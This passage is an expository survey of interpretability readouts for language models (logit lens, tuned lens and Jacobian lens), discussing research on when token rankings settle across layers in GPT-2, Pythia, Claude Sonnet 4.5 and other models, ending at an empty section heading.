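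Geva and colleagues found that the tokens a single vector promotes often share a concept that people can recognise. This would explain why related words such as " enormous" and " massive" appear together before one continuation clearly leads the rankings. It also means that a token can rise because it belongs to a suitable group, even if no unit promotes that token specifically. Geva and colleagues also used the vectors to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50 percent, which is evidence that the vectors affect real output and some evidence that the concepts are more than patterns people read into lists of words. However, these vectors come only from the feed-forward networks, and attention adds its own vectors to the same state.

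### Frequent tokens at the early layers

If early layers have little information about the context, the top token might be a common one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues tested this in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points, recorded the top token at every layer, and grouped the tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

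In Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer but 33 percent at the last. When one of them was the top token at the first layer, a different token was on top by the final layer almost 80 percent of the time. First-layer top tokens from outside the 1,000 most frequent changed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues report a similar trend for GPT2-XL.

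These results come from the tuned lens, which passes each hidden state through a trained linear map and offset before the unembedding. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens instead, they found the opposite, with tokens from outside the 1,000 most frequent dominating the early layers. An ordinary logit-lens plot of DistilGPT-2 may therefore show an odd token like "Garland" in the first rows, where the tuned-lens results might suggest " the".

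Gupta and colleagues attribute the rare tokens to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. They also tested whether training the tuned lens had created the preference for frequent tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, they reduced the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, but "the" remained the second most common top token at the early layers, which makes a simple training bias less likely. However, a readout trained to match the final distribution will favour common tokens whenever a state reveals little about the next one. The result is therefore good evidence that early states contain little usable context, but weaker evidence that the model itself first predicts " the" and then replaces it.

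Different kinds of words also reach rank 1 at different depths. Gupta and colleagues used 100,000 prefixes for each part of speech and recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction first reached rank 1. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached it around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Function words also reached rank 1 earlier in GPT2-XL. Part of this may be coincidence, since a readout that nearly always ranks common words first will sometimes match the final prediction when that is a common word. But the same order appeared when they recorded the last time a token crossed each rank threshold, which excludes brief early matches.

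When a factual answer had several tokens, the first token emerged at a later layer than the others in both GPT2-XL and Pythia-6.9B. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, "City" is much easier to predict, so the layer at which a token emerges depends on how much of the answer the prompt already contains. These figures include only answers that the model got right.

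One of their tests resembles Alammar's choice between " is" and " are". Pythia-6.9B had to label the sentiment of a text as "positive" or "negative" after four worked examples. Both labels reached the top ranks in the first half of the model, but "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. GPT2-XL had extreme preferences of this kind. Other models can therefore also favor a default answer until almost the last layer, as DistilGPT-2 did with Alammar's sentence, but the cause may be different.

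### The order in which the top ranks settle

A token can reach rank 1, lose it and regain it later. Geva and colleagues considered the top rank settled at the earliest layer after which the same token always holds it. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended this definition to rank 2, rank 3 and so on to find when the order becomes stable. In their illustration from GPT2-XL, "toy" settles at rank 1 at layer 44, "ball" at rank 2 at layer 45 and "ribbon" at rank 3 at layer 46.

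They then applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news texts. On average, rank 1 settled first, followed by ranks 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order, and every difference between neighbouring ranks was statistically significant. In a stricter test, which counted two ranks settling at the same layer as a failure, agreement with the expected order was only moderate, but higher than in any of 1,000 random shuffles. So ranks tend to settle in this order, but individual prompts can depart from it.

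The analysis covers only positions where rank 1 settled within the first 85 percent of the layers, to leave enough layers for the other ranks. In a 48-layer model, this cutoff falls just before layer 41, so the analysis would have excluded the "toy" example. The results therefore don't describe positions where the top token changes near the end, as it did in DistilGPT-2's response to "The keys to the cabinet".

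Tokens that settle early do seem to be better predictions. When GPT2-XL's top-ranked token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17 percent if it was determined only in the last layer.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model performs a series of separate tasks, choosing the first token, then the second, and so on. They found the same order, up to the fourth token, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, and concluded that the architecture produces it. But a model with random weights hasn't learned to choose tokens, which suggests a simpler explanation. The highest logits tend to be further apart than those below them. If the 50,257 logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between ranks 1 and 2 would be about twice the gap between ranks 2 and 3, and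 three times the gap between ranks 3 and 4. The top token can also be displaced only from below, while the others can swap places with a token on either side. Small changes in the late layers would therefore keep reordering the lower ranks for longer, even without a sequence of tasks.

Lioubashevski and colleagues' main causal evidence comes from pairs of positions in the same text where GPT2-XL predicted the same next token but settled on it at different layers. In one pair, "artist" settled at layer 25 at one position and at layer 40 at the other. They copied the state after layer 25 from the first position into the next layer at the second, and "artist" then settled at layer 26. Across 200 pairs, copying a state from the settling layer or later often had this effect, while copying an earlier one almost never did. They interpret this as a switch that starts the next task. But the copied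 state also contained the lead "artist" had already built up, so the same result could also occur without a separate switch, if later layers were too weak to overturn that lead.

### Where the answer is in the prompt

The layout of a prompt can also change how many layers a prediction takes to settle. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2. In a sentence about the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, " in" after "figure" and " of" after "field" ranked first from an early layer onward. In a harder task, the model had to answer a question from several documents, only one of which was relevant. Kongmanee varied the number of documents and the position of the relevant one, and ran the experiment ten times independently.

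The measure was how many layers passed between the correct token first reaching rank 1 and staying there. If a token reached rank 1 at layer 7, lost it at layer 8 and held it from layer 11 onwards, the gap would be four layers. On average, the gap was largest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt and smaller when it was at the beginning or end. Accuracy was lowest for documents in the middle. The correct token first reached rank 1 at a similar depth in each case, but took more layers to become stable when the document was in the middle.

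Kongmanee calls these results preliminary, and they may not extend to long documents because GPT-2, the only model named for the experiments, accepts at most 1,024 tokens. DistilGPT-2 has only six layers, so the gap could not exceed five, and a difference of one or two layers would be hard to interpret without many prompts.

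## Does a middle layer's ranking reflect what that layer holds?

A middle layer's ranking reflects only the information that the unembedding matrix can decode. Training fitted that matrix to states that had passed through every block, and an earlier state may hold information in a form that later blocks can use but the unembedding cannot. Two newer readouts, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, are designed to correct for this. They often rank different tokens first for the same state, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output and the Jacobian lens estimates how the state influences that output.

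### How the unembedding can miss information

Take a hidden state with three numbers, and ignore the final layer norm. The unembedding row for " is" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for " are" is (0, 1, 0). The third number records whether the subject is plural (3) or singular (−3), and neither row uses it. A later block adds the third number to the second:

| Subject | Middle state | Logits of " is" and " are" | Later state | Logits of " is" and " are" |
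|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0, 3) | 1 and 0 | (1, 3, 3) | 1 and 3 |
| Singular | (1, 0, −3) | 1 and 0 | (1, −3, −3) | 1 and −3 |

The logit lens gives both middle states the same ranking, with " is" first, although they differ in the feature that determines the verb. This is another possible explanation for Alammar's plot of "The keys to the cabinet", in which DistilGPT-2 ranks " is" above " are" until the last layer. Layers 0 to 4 may already encode whether the subject is singular or plural, but in a direction that has little effect on the difference between these two logits.

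The ranking can also misrepresent what a direction encodes. Suppose an early layer marks the current token as a noun using a direction that lines up with the unembedding rows of a few unrelated words. Those words will then rank highly after every noun. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in language models, describes the logit lens as assuming that a concept at a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

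Leaving out the later blocks causes a further error. If those blocks lower the logit of " is" by 2 on almost every prompt, the final ranking includes this adjustment but the middle layer's ranking does not, so " is" will look too strong at that layer regardless of the prompt.

### Tests across model families

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) made what appears to be the first systematic test of the logit lens. They applied an extended version of the lens to the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on an excerpt from a scientific abstract. The extended version, which nostalgebraist devised in 2021 after the plain lens failed on GPT-Neo models, also runs the model's last block.

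In BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. OPT-125M has 12 layers and a hidden state of 768 numbers, like GPT-2, so a model's small size doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work on it. Using the same vocabulary matrix for input and output could encourage this error, but GPT2-XL does that too, and many of its input tokens fell far down the rankings.

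Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the logit lens favours certain tokens in general. They averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, both at a middle layer and at the final layer. An unbiased readout would give the same average at both layers, even if it were wrong about individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the middle layer's average probability for a token is typically about one-sixteenth of the final layer's, taking the geometric mean over tokens drawn from the final averages. The final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

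With a biased lens, an observer can predict that certain tokens will rise or fall across layers before seeing the prompt. A rational person revising a belief as evidence comes in can't predict which way their next revision will go, since they would already have made it. The bias therefore undermines reading plots of rankings across layers as a record of belief revision.

Comparing logit differences between two prompts, such as the two cabinet sentences, removes much of this bias, because if the lens adds the same amount to the " is" logit after both prompts, that amount cancels out. The cancellation is only approximate, because the final layer norm rescales each state differently. The comparison also doesn't help when the readout is insensitive to the relevant direction, as in the three-number example.

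To find out why the logit lens fails, Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia-12B by how the numbers in their hidden states vary together across texts. Two coordinates with very large variance first appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Even with these removed, the patterns of variation were less similar between layers that were farther apart. In many models the pattern also changed sharply at the final layer, where the unembedding normally operates.

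The plain logit lens does better on GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues say it works reasonably well. They plot perplexity curves for the GPT-2 models but don't state the values. In those curves, as in every other model family they tested, their own readout had lower perplexity than the logit lens. They did not test DistilGPT-2.

### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before the model's own output step. Aₗ is a square matrix and bₗ a vector, which together form what Belrose and colleagues call the translator for layer l:

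zᵢ(l) = uᵢ · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The offset bₗ stands in for what later blocks add on average, and the matrix Aₗ can move information into directions that the unembedding uses. In the three-number example, a matrix that adds the third number to the second would turn (1, 0, 3) into (1, 3, 3), and " are" would rank first at the middle layer. Setting Aₗ to the identity matrix and bₗ to zero gives the logit lens.

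Training a translator takes four steps:

1. Freeze the language model, including its final layer norm and unembedding, and start the translator as the identity.
2. Run the model on ordinary text and keep both the hidden state at layer l and the final probabilities at every position.
3. Pass the hidden state through the translator and the output step, then compute the divergence KL(final ‖ lens).
4. Adjust Aₗ and bₗ to reduce the average divergence, and repeat.

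This is the same kind of loss used to train DistilGPT-2, but here the teacher is the model's own final layer and the student is one layer's translator. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Fitting translators for every layer of a model took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. They also tried training a new unembedding for each layer, but this needed more steps and larger batches and often ended with worse perplexity.

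The tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens, and its results varied less between independently trained models. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss. In Pythia-12B, this loss was greater when the two layers' patterns of variation were less alike (rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss). This supports the idea that the translators correct for drift between layers.

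Two applications show the size of the improvement more clearly. In the first, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia-12B's top answer to a multiple-choice question stopped changing. They expected questions whose answers settled in later layers to be ones the model learned later in training. This relationship was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one task, about whether a sentence answers a question, only the tuned lens showed a positive correlation (0.41, compared with −0.10 for the logit lens).

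The second application was detecting prompts that contained an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer. A detector looked for unusual changes in the answers' probabilities across the layers of Pythia-12B. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one version of the detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of science questions, the logit lens did slightly better, scoring 0.70 to the tuned lens's 0.64.

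### Is the tuned lens only predicting the output?

The tuned lens's training target can make its rankings misleading about what a layer holds. Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of a planet that it describes without naming. The model may first identify Mars and then retrieve its colour, red. The tuned lens reduces its loss by ranking " red" first as soon as the hidden state gives enough information to guess it. If the state contains only Mars, a translator can learn to turn the direction for Mars into a high logit for " red", so the ranking would show the answer before the model had retrieved it.

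A translator may also rely on information that the model never uses. Suppose the three-number state had a fourth number that was high whenever " are" was coming, but no later block or unembedding row used it. That number would still help the tuned lens predict the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, makes the same point about trained classifiers, whose high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from a hidden state but not that later layers use it.

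Belrose and colleagues reply that they train their translators to match the model's final probabilities, not the actual next tokens, so training doesn't push the translators to learn information the model lacks. This is a good answer to the worry that a translator might become a better language model than the model itself. But the final probabilities can reflect information that has not yet been computed at layer 3, and training still favors a translator that predicts it.

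They also ran two causal checks. For the first, they replaced the hidden state's value along a direction with its average over many texts, and searched for the directions where this changed the tuned lens's output most. They then made the same replacements inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

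In the second check, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia-160M to test whether the two outputs changed in the same way. They replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, one position at a time, and compared the changes in the probabilities. Agreement was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

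These results are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model uses, but they don't resolve the objection about Mars. Erasing the direction for Mars would lower " red" in both the model's output and the lens's ranking, so the lens would pass both checks without ever listing " Mars".

### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) proposed a readout that does not learn from the model's predictions. They tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method changes a hidden state slightly and measures how the final state changes. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. For a model with DistilGPT-2's dimensions, it has 768 rows and 768 columns. The entry in row i and column k is the change in the i-th number in the final state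 per unit of change in the k-th number at the earlier layer.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average. With t for the position of the hidden state and t′ for that position or any later one,

Jₗ = the average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) over prompts and over all t and t′ ≥ t

zᵢ(l) = uᵢ · norm(Jₗhₗ)

In the three-number example, raising the third number by 0.1 at the middle layer raises both the second and third numbers by 0.1 at the end. Jₗ therefore adds the third number to the second, and the Jacobian lens ranks " are" first for the plural subject, as a well-trained tuned lens would. The tuned lens would also draw on the fourth number, which the model leaves unused, but the Jacobian lens would give it no influence on the logits of " is" and " are" because nudging it doesn't change those logits.

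To fit the lens, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. For each sequence, they worked backward from every number in the target state to find how much each earlier number affected it, then averaged the results over positions and sequences. A lens fitted on only 10 sequences still recovered more of the hidden concepts in their tests than the logit lens or the tuned lens did.

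Rankings from the Jacobian lens mean something different from those of the other two lenses. The average includes effects on later positions, so a high-ranked token is one that the state tends to make the model produce now or later, and isn't necessarily a candidate for the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly as it counted, although neither word appears in the prompt or the response.

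They average over many contexts to separate the words that a state generally makes the model likely to say from the particular use of that state in one prompt. Averaging can also hide real effects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

length of Jₗv = average effect × consistency across later positions × consistency across contexts

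Each consistency lies between 0 and 1. If nudging a direction raises " are" by 2 points in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the effect is large in every context but averages to zero, so the lens shows nothing. Directions with brief effects also count for less than those with lasting effects, so a document's topic should be easier to see than the class of the next word. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. In four openly available language models, they found that the average Jacobian looked quite different from the Jacobians of individual prompts.

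### Three readouts of the same states

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a prompt with a hidden step, like the planet example. They give layers as percentages of the model's depth. From early in the middle layers onward, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58, then "Mars" and "red", as the Jacobian lens did. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower in its lists at some layers.

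They then tested six sets of prompts, each of which required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They scored each lens by how high it ranked that concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including the multi-step questions. The tuned lens came last overall. It recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, which is expected because it is trained to predict that token.

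Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the Jacobian lens defines its directions by their average effect on the output. Still, the comparison suggests that these averages remain useful on prompts the researchers chose for a different purpose.

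The order reversed on the test that Belrose and colleagues used. The tuned lens was closest to the model's final probabilities at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was further from them than the logit lens through most of the model. Low perplexity or close agreement with the output therefore can't establish that a readout shows what a layer holds. A lens that listed only "Mars" at a middle layer would agree poorly with the output but might still be the most informative.

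None of the lenses gave meaningful rankings in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. At these layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing its offset made its results almost identical to the logit lens's. Its better predictions there therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every prompt. The common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found at the top of the early layers' rankings may have the same source.

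### The filler-token test in DeepSeek V3

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found almost no difference between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Their prompts asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. Before answering, the model processed ten dots that carried no information. The researchers looked for the two numbers and their sum in the hidden states after the question, using 244 prompts that the model answered correctly. They ranked only whole-number tokens and reported the combination of layer and position at which each hidden value was most often at rank 1:

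| Hidden value | Best layer and position | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | Layer 50, at the label before the dots | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second number | Layer 51, at one of the dots | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | Layer 59, where the answer begins | 88.5% | 88.1% |

The gaps are three, five and one prompts out of 244. Both lenses were most accurate at the same layer and position for each value, so the Jacobian lens did not show the numbers earlier.

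The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All three best layers are in the last fifth of DeepSeek V3, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses converge in late layers. In their study, the Jacobian lens's advantage came mostly from earlier layers and from concepts such as a language or a misspelled word. Brauer and colleagues fitted their lens to 100 sequences instead of 1,000, but the results with 10 sequences in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest this is unlikely to explain the difference.

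The restriction to whole numbers also matters because, in the first two-thirds of DeepSeek V3, the Jacobian lens that Brauer and colleagues used raises all number tokens together. A ranking of the whole vocabulary could therefore make a number look prominent only because it is a number. The Jacobian lens corrects one mismatch between layers but can still be biased towards certain groups of tokens.

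Brauer and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no trained lens. At each layer and position, they averaged every token's logit-lens probability over many prompts and subtracted this average from the token's probability on a single prompt. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which had to guess the hidden numbers. When the filler was dots, the correction raised the share of prompts for which the model's first two guesses were both right from 73.8 to 82.4 percent. It could make the guesses worse when the filler was a sequence of numbers. With a smaller guessing model, the share of cases with both numbers among the first ten guesses fell from 90.6 to 79.1 percent, because the subtraction also removed digits that were part of the answer.

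### What a list of tokens leaves out

Even a well-fitted lens describes a hidden state with single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with combinations of up to about 25 of the Jacobian lens's token directions, which accounted for no more than 10 percent of the variance at any layer. The remaining variance isn't necessarily important, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can matter greatly to the Jacobian lens and explain almost none of the variance, or the reverse.

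Another experiment shows more directly that a model can use information that is missing from the top-ranked tokens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked for the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the Jacobian lens's top tokens as the model read the passage. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared over the same passage. The model must have held the tense in both cases, because its predictions were consistent with it.

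In a prompt like "The keys to the cabinet", a layer of DistilGPT-2 might encode that the subject is plural without ranking "plural" or " are" highly. To check, a researcher could train a simple classifier to tell singular from plural subjects using the layer's hidden states. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such a classifier with one trained on random labels, since a flexible classifier may succeed on both sets of labels. Success on only the real labels would show that the layer holds the information, but not that the model uses it.

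### Fitting a lens to DistilGPT-2

None of these researchers fitted a tuned lens or a Jacobian lens to DistilGPT-2, so anyone who wants one will probably have to fit it. Using GPT-2's translators instead is possible but risky. Belrose and colleagues found that translators from LLaMA-13B worked well on Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. DistilGPT-2 differs more from GPT-2, because it started training with only half of GPT-2's blocks.

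A tuned lens for DistilGPT-2 needs five translators, for layers 0 to 4, since the output step already fits layer 5. Each translator has 768² + 768 = 590,592 adjustable numbers. The total is just under 3 million, less than 4 percent of the model's size. The published recipe's passages would have to be shortened from 2,048 tokens to the 1,024 that DistilGPT-2 accepts, and the training text should be changed to something that resembles OpenWebTextCorpus. For GPT-2, Belrose and colleagues had to use a different collection, the Pile, because OpenAI has not released a validation set.

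A version with the offset but no matrix would also be worth fitting. If this simpler lens predicts the output as well as the full one at layer 0 or 1, the full lens's improvement over the logit lens at that layer comes from general token frequencies rather than information about the prompt.

A Jacobian lens requires no training, but computing it takes many backward passes through the model. The target state has 768 numbers, so 100 sequences take 76,800 passes and 1,000 sequences take 768,000. A program can run these passes in batches, and each pass covers all the earlier layers. One graphics processor can manage this for a model with only six blocks. The lens should be computed from the exact weights under study. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, used ready-made Jacobian lenses for Qwen and Llama models but refitted the one for Gemma because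 the available lens came from a version without instruction training.

Two of the usual settings, the target state and the positions where effects are measured, need rethinking for a model this shallow. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the state before the last block, because including that block sometimes added noise. In DistilGPT-2 this would leave out block 5, one of the model's six blocks and the only one after which " are" overtook " is" in Alammar's plot. The lens at layer 4 would also be identical to the logit lens. For questions about the next token, the final state is the better target, and it makes sense to measure effects only at the same position, a variant Gurnee and colleagues also tested.

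It is unclear whether the result would be readable. Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In DistilGPT-2, that range would cover layers 2, 3 and 4, but the stages of processing may not take up the same proportions of a six-layer model. A reasonable first test would apply all three lenses to both cabinet sentences and compare how much the plural subject raises " are" relative to " is" at each layer. A clear increase at layer 3 in the tuned or Jacobian lens, with none in the logit lens, would suggest that the layer already held information that the unembedding missed.

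## Is the top-ranked token at one layer the model's decision?

A trained lens can give a better picture of what a layer holds, but a different token may still rank first after the next block. Researchers often describe models as deciding partway through. Barez and colleagues, for example, present the logit lens as a way to see when and where a model commits to an output. This description is partly right, because the top token often stops changing before the last layer, and some methods for speeding up language models use this. However, later layers also reverse many rankings, and even the final ranking determines the next token only if the program always picks the top-ranked token.

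### When the top token stops changing

Suppose DistilGPT-2's top tokens at layers 0 to 5 are " same", " floor", " mat", " mat", " mat" and " mat". *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) would call layer 2 the settling layer, because " mat" stays on top from there. A model cut off after block 2 would have put the same token first. Judged by the top token alone, blocks 3 to 5 look redundant and layer 2 looks like the point of decision.

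We can identify the settling layer only after the last block has run. At layer 2, a " mat" that will stay on top may look just like one that another token will overtake at layer 4. Every prediction also has a settling layer by definition, since the final layer always qualifies, so finding one is no evidence of a decision. It is more informative to ask how early the top token settles, and whether anyone could have known at that layer that it would stay on top.

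*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), which argues that transformers commit to answers, uses a measure with a similar limitation. It ranks the tokens for the four options of a multiple-choice question at every layer, groups the options by their final rank and averages each group's rank over many questions. Because of this grouping, the four averages at the last layer must be 1, 2, 3 and 4, whatever the model does. Some separation is therefore inevitable, though an abrupt separation well before the last layer would be interesting. These ranks also leave out the rest of the vocabulary, as Ecco's `rankings_watch` does.

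Blocks after the settling layer still change the probabilities behind the ranking, which matters if the program draws tokens at random. They also affect later words, because block 4 at a later position uses the states that entered block 4 at earlier positions. If DistilGPT-2 stopped after block 2 at the final " the", that position would have no state entering block 4, and the program would need a substitute.

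### How often early and final top tokens agree

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, measured how often the top token at each layer matched the final one in GPT-2 models of four sizes. They used single sentences from Wikipedia and tested one random position in each. They read the top tokens with the logit lens and also with matrices that convert each layer's states into estimates of the final state. They fitted these matrices by linear regression on 9,000 sentences. The matrices are fitted to match the final state, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the output probabilities.

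At GPT2-XL's early layers, the top token from the fitted matrices matched the model's final top token 28 to 45 percent of the time. It was among the final top five 52 to 74 percent of the time and among the top ten 62 to 82 percent of the time. The logit lens's match rate for the final top token was more than 20 percentage points lower at every layer up to 44, and below 25 percent at the early layers. So the top token at an early layer is often a plausible candidate, but it usually isn't the final one.

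Yom Din and colleagues also plotted agreement against the fraction of layers completed, and the curves for the 12-, 24-, 36- and 48-layer models largely overlapped. If DistilGPT-2 followed the same curve, its layer 2 would agree with its output about as often as GPT-2's layer 5 agrees with GPT-2's output. But they did not test DistilGPT-2, and distillation may have changed the curve.

Newer models can be very different. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, applied a more lenient test, checking whether the final top token was among a layer's top three. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40 percent in the middle layers and approached 100 percent only after layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19, then rose sharply at layer 21. The logit lens would have shown no sign of a decision for most of Kimi-Audio's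 computation, although an earlier layer might have held the answer in a form that the lens can't decode.

### Stopping the model early

Early exit is a stricter test of whether a model has decided, because the program must choose when to stop without seeing the later layers. Yom Din and colleagues used a rule from earlier work that stops at the first layer where the top token's lead is large enough:

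p₁ − p₂ > 0.9λ + 0.1 exp(−4i/N)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, i is the position in the text and N is the average input length. λ controls how strict the rule is, and the last term raises the threshold slightly near the start of a text. If λ is 0.3 and i equals N, the threshold is about 0.27, or 27 percentage points. The invented layer B would not pass, because " floor" had 50.4 percent and " mat" had 45.6, a lead of only 4.8 points. The program would therefore continue to the next layer and avoid wrongly choosing " floor". The final layer would pass, since " mat" leads there by 44.5 points.

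With the rule set to agree with the full 24-layer GPT-2 on 95 percent of tokens, the program skipped an average of 3.3 layers using the fitted matrices and 1.4 using the logit lens, so it still ran more than 20 layers. If the errors were independent, only 36 percent of 20-token continuations would match the full model's entirely. This is fairly weak support for the idea that GPT-2's decisions are settled long before the last layer.

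These savings also leave out the computation needed for checking. Finding the two highest probabilities requires scoring the whole vocabulary, which takes about 38.6 million multiplications in DistilGPT-2, while a block needs only about 7.1 million on a short prompt. A check that doesn't end in an exit therefore adds more computation than all five blocks after block 0. In the 24-layer GPT-2, a check takes about as much computation as four blocks, which is more than the average saving. Early exit reduces total computation only with a simpler test or with a model whose blocks are larger relative to its vocabulary.

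A poor result at an early exit could come from the readout. Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, reduced this problem by training a new unembedding for every second layer of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The relevance of the generated text to the prompt still rose steadily with exit depth, as did accuracy on LAMBADA, a benchmark of passages whose last word depends on the wider context. The later blocks must therefore add something that a linear readout can't get from an earlier state.

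### Leaders that lose their place

Results in *Darkness Visible* (2026) let us estimate how often the correct token ranks first at some layer but not at the output. Across 204,800 tokens of text, a 12-layer language model ranked the actual next token first at its output 39.0 percent of the time. With the tuned lens, that token ranked first in at least one layer 47 percent of the time. The correct token therefore lost first place by the output for about 8 percent of all tokens, or roughly one in six of the cases where it ever ranked first.

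Some of these early leads were probably lucky matches on common words. The calculation also misses cases where one wrong token replaced another. On balance, the late layers improved the predictions, with logit-lens accuracy rising from 22.7 percent at layer 8 to 39.0 percent at layer 11.

How much the later layers matter depends on the prompt. In the same model, "Lincoln" ranked first after "Abraham" from layer 0 onward. In another prompt, "moon" overtook "planet" in the feed-forward network of block 10, and in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" reached rank 1 only at layer 11. In GPT2-XL, " plasma" also rose late.

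Treating one layer's top-ranked token as the model's decision can lead to a wrong conclusion about the model's behaviour. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student looked for gender stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". A report based on the middle layers could have attributed to the model a stereotyped answer it did not give.

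### A word that rises and then falls

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied what happens when an instruction forbids the most natural answer. Rana ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on 2,500 prompts that each called for one particular word, both with and without an instruction not to use that word. A run with the instruction counted as a success if the word did not appear when the model always chose its top-ranked token.

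The clearest comparison covers 903 prompts where the model would have given the word a probability of at least 80 percent without the instruction. The instruction worked on 465 of them and failed on 438. The average probabilities of the word's first token at the last layer were:

| Condition | Prompts where the instruction worked | Prompts where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 93% | 94% |
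| With the instruction | 22% | 86% |

Through the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability before layer 22 in either the successful or the failed runs. With the instruction, its probability then rose in both groups. In the successful runs, it peaked around layer 25 and fell over the last two layers, while in the failed runs it kept rising. The averages don't show how many successful runs had the word at rank 1 at layer 25. Still, a reading at that layer would have greatly overstated the word's final probability in those runs, and the last two blocks helped the model follow the instruction.

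In the successful runs, the last block raised the forbidden word's logit even though the word's probability fell. Rana split the final logit into each component's contribution. The last feed-forward network added 9.7 points and the last attention sublayer subtracted 1.2, for a net gain of 8.5. The probability presumably fell because other tokens' logits rose more. In the failures, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points and attention subtracted 0.8.

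### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

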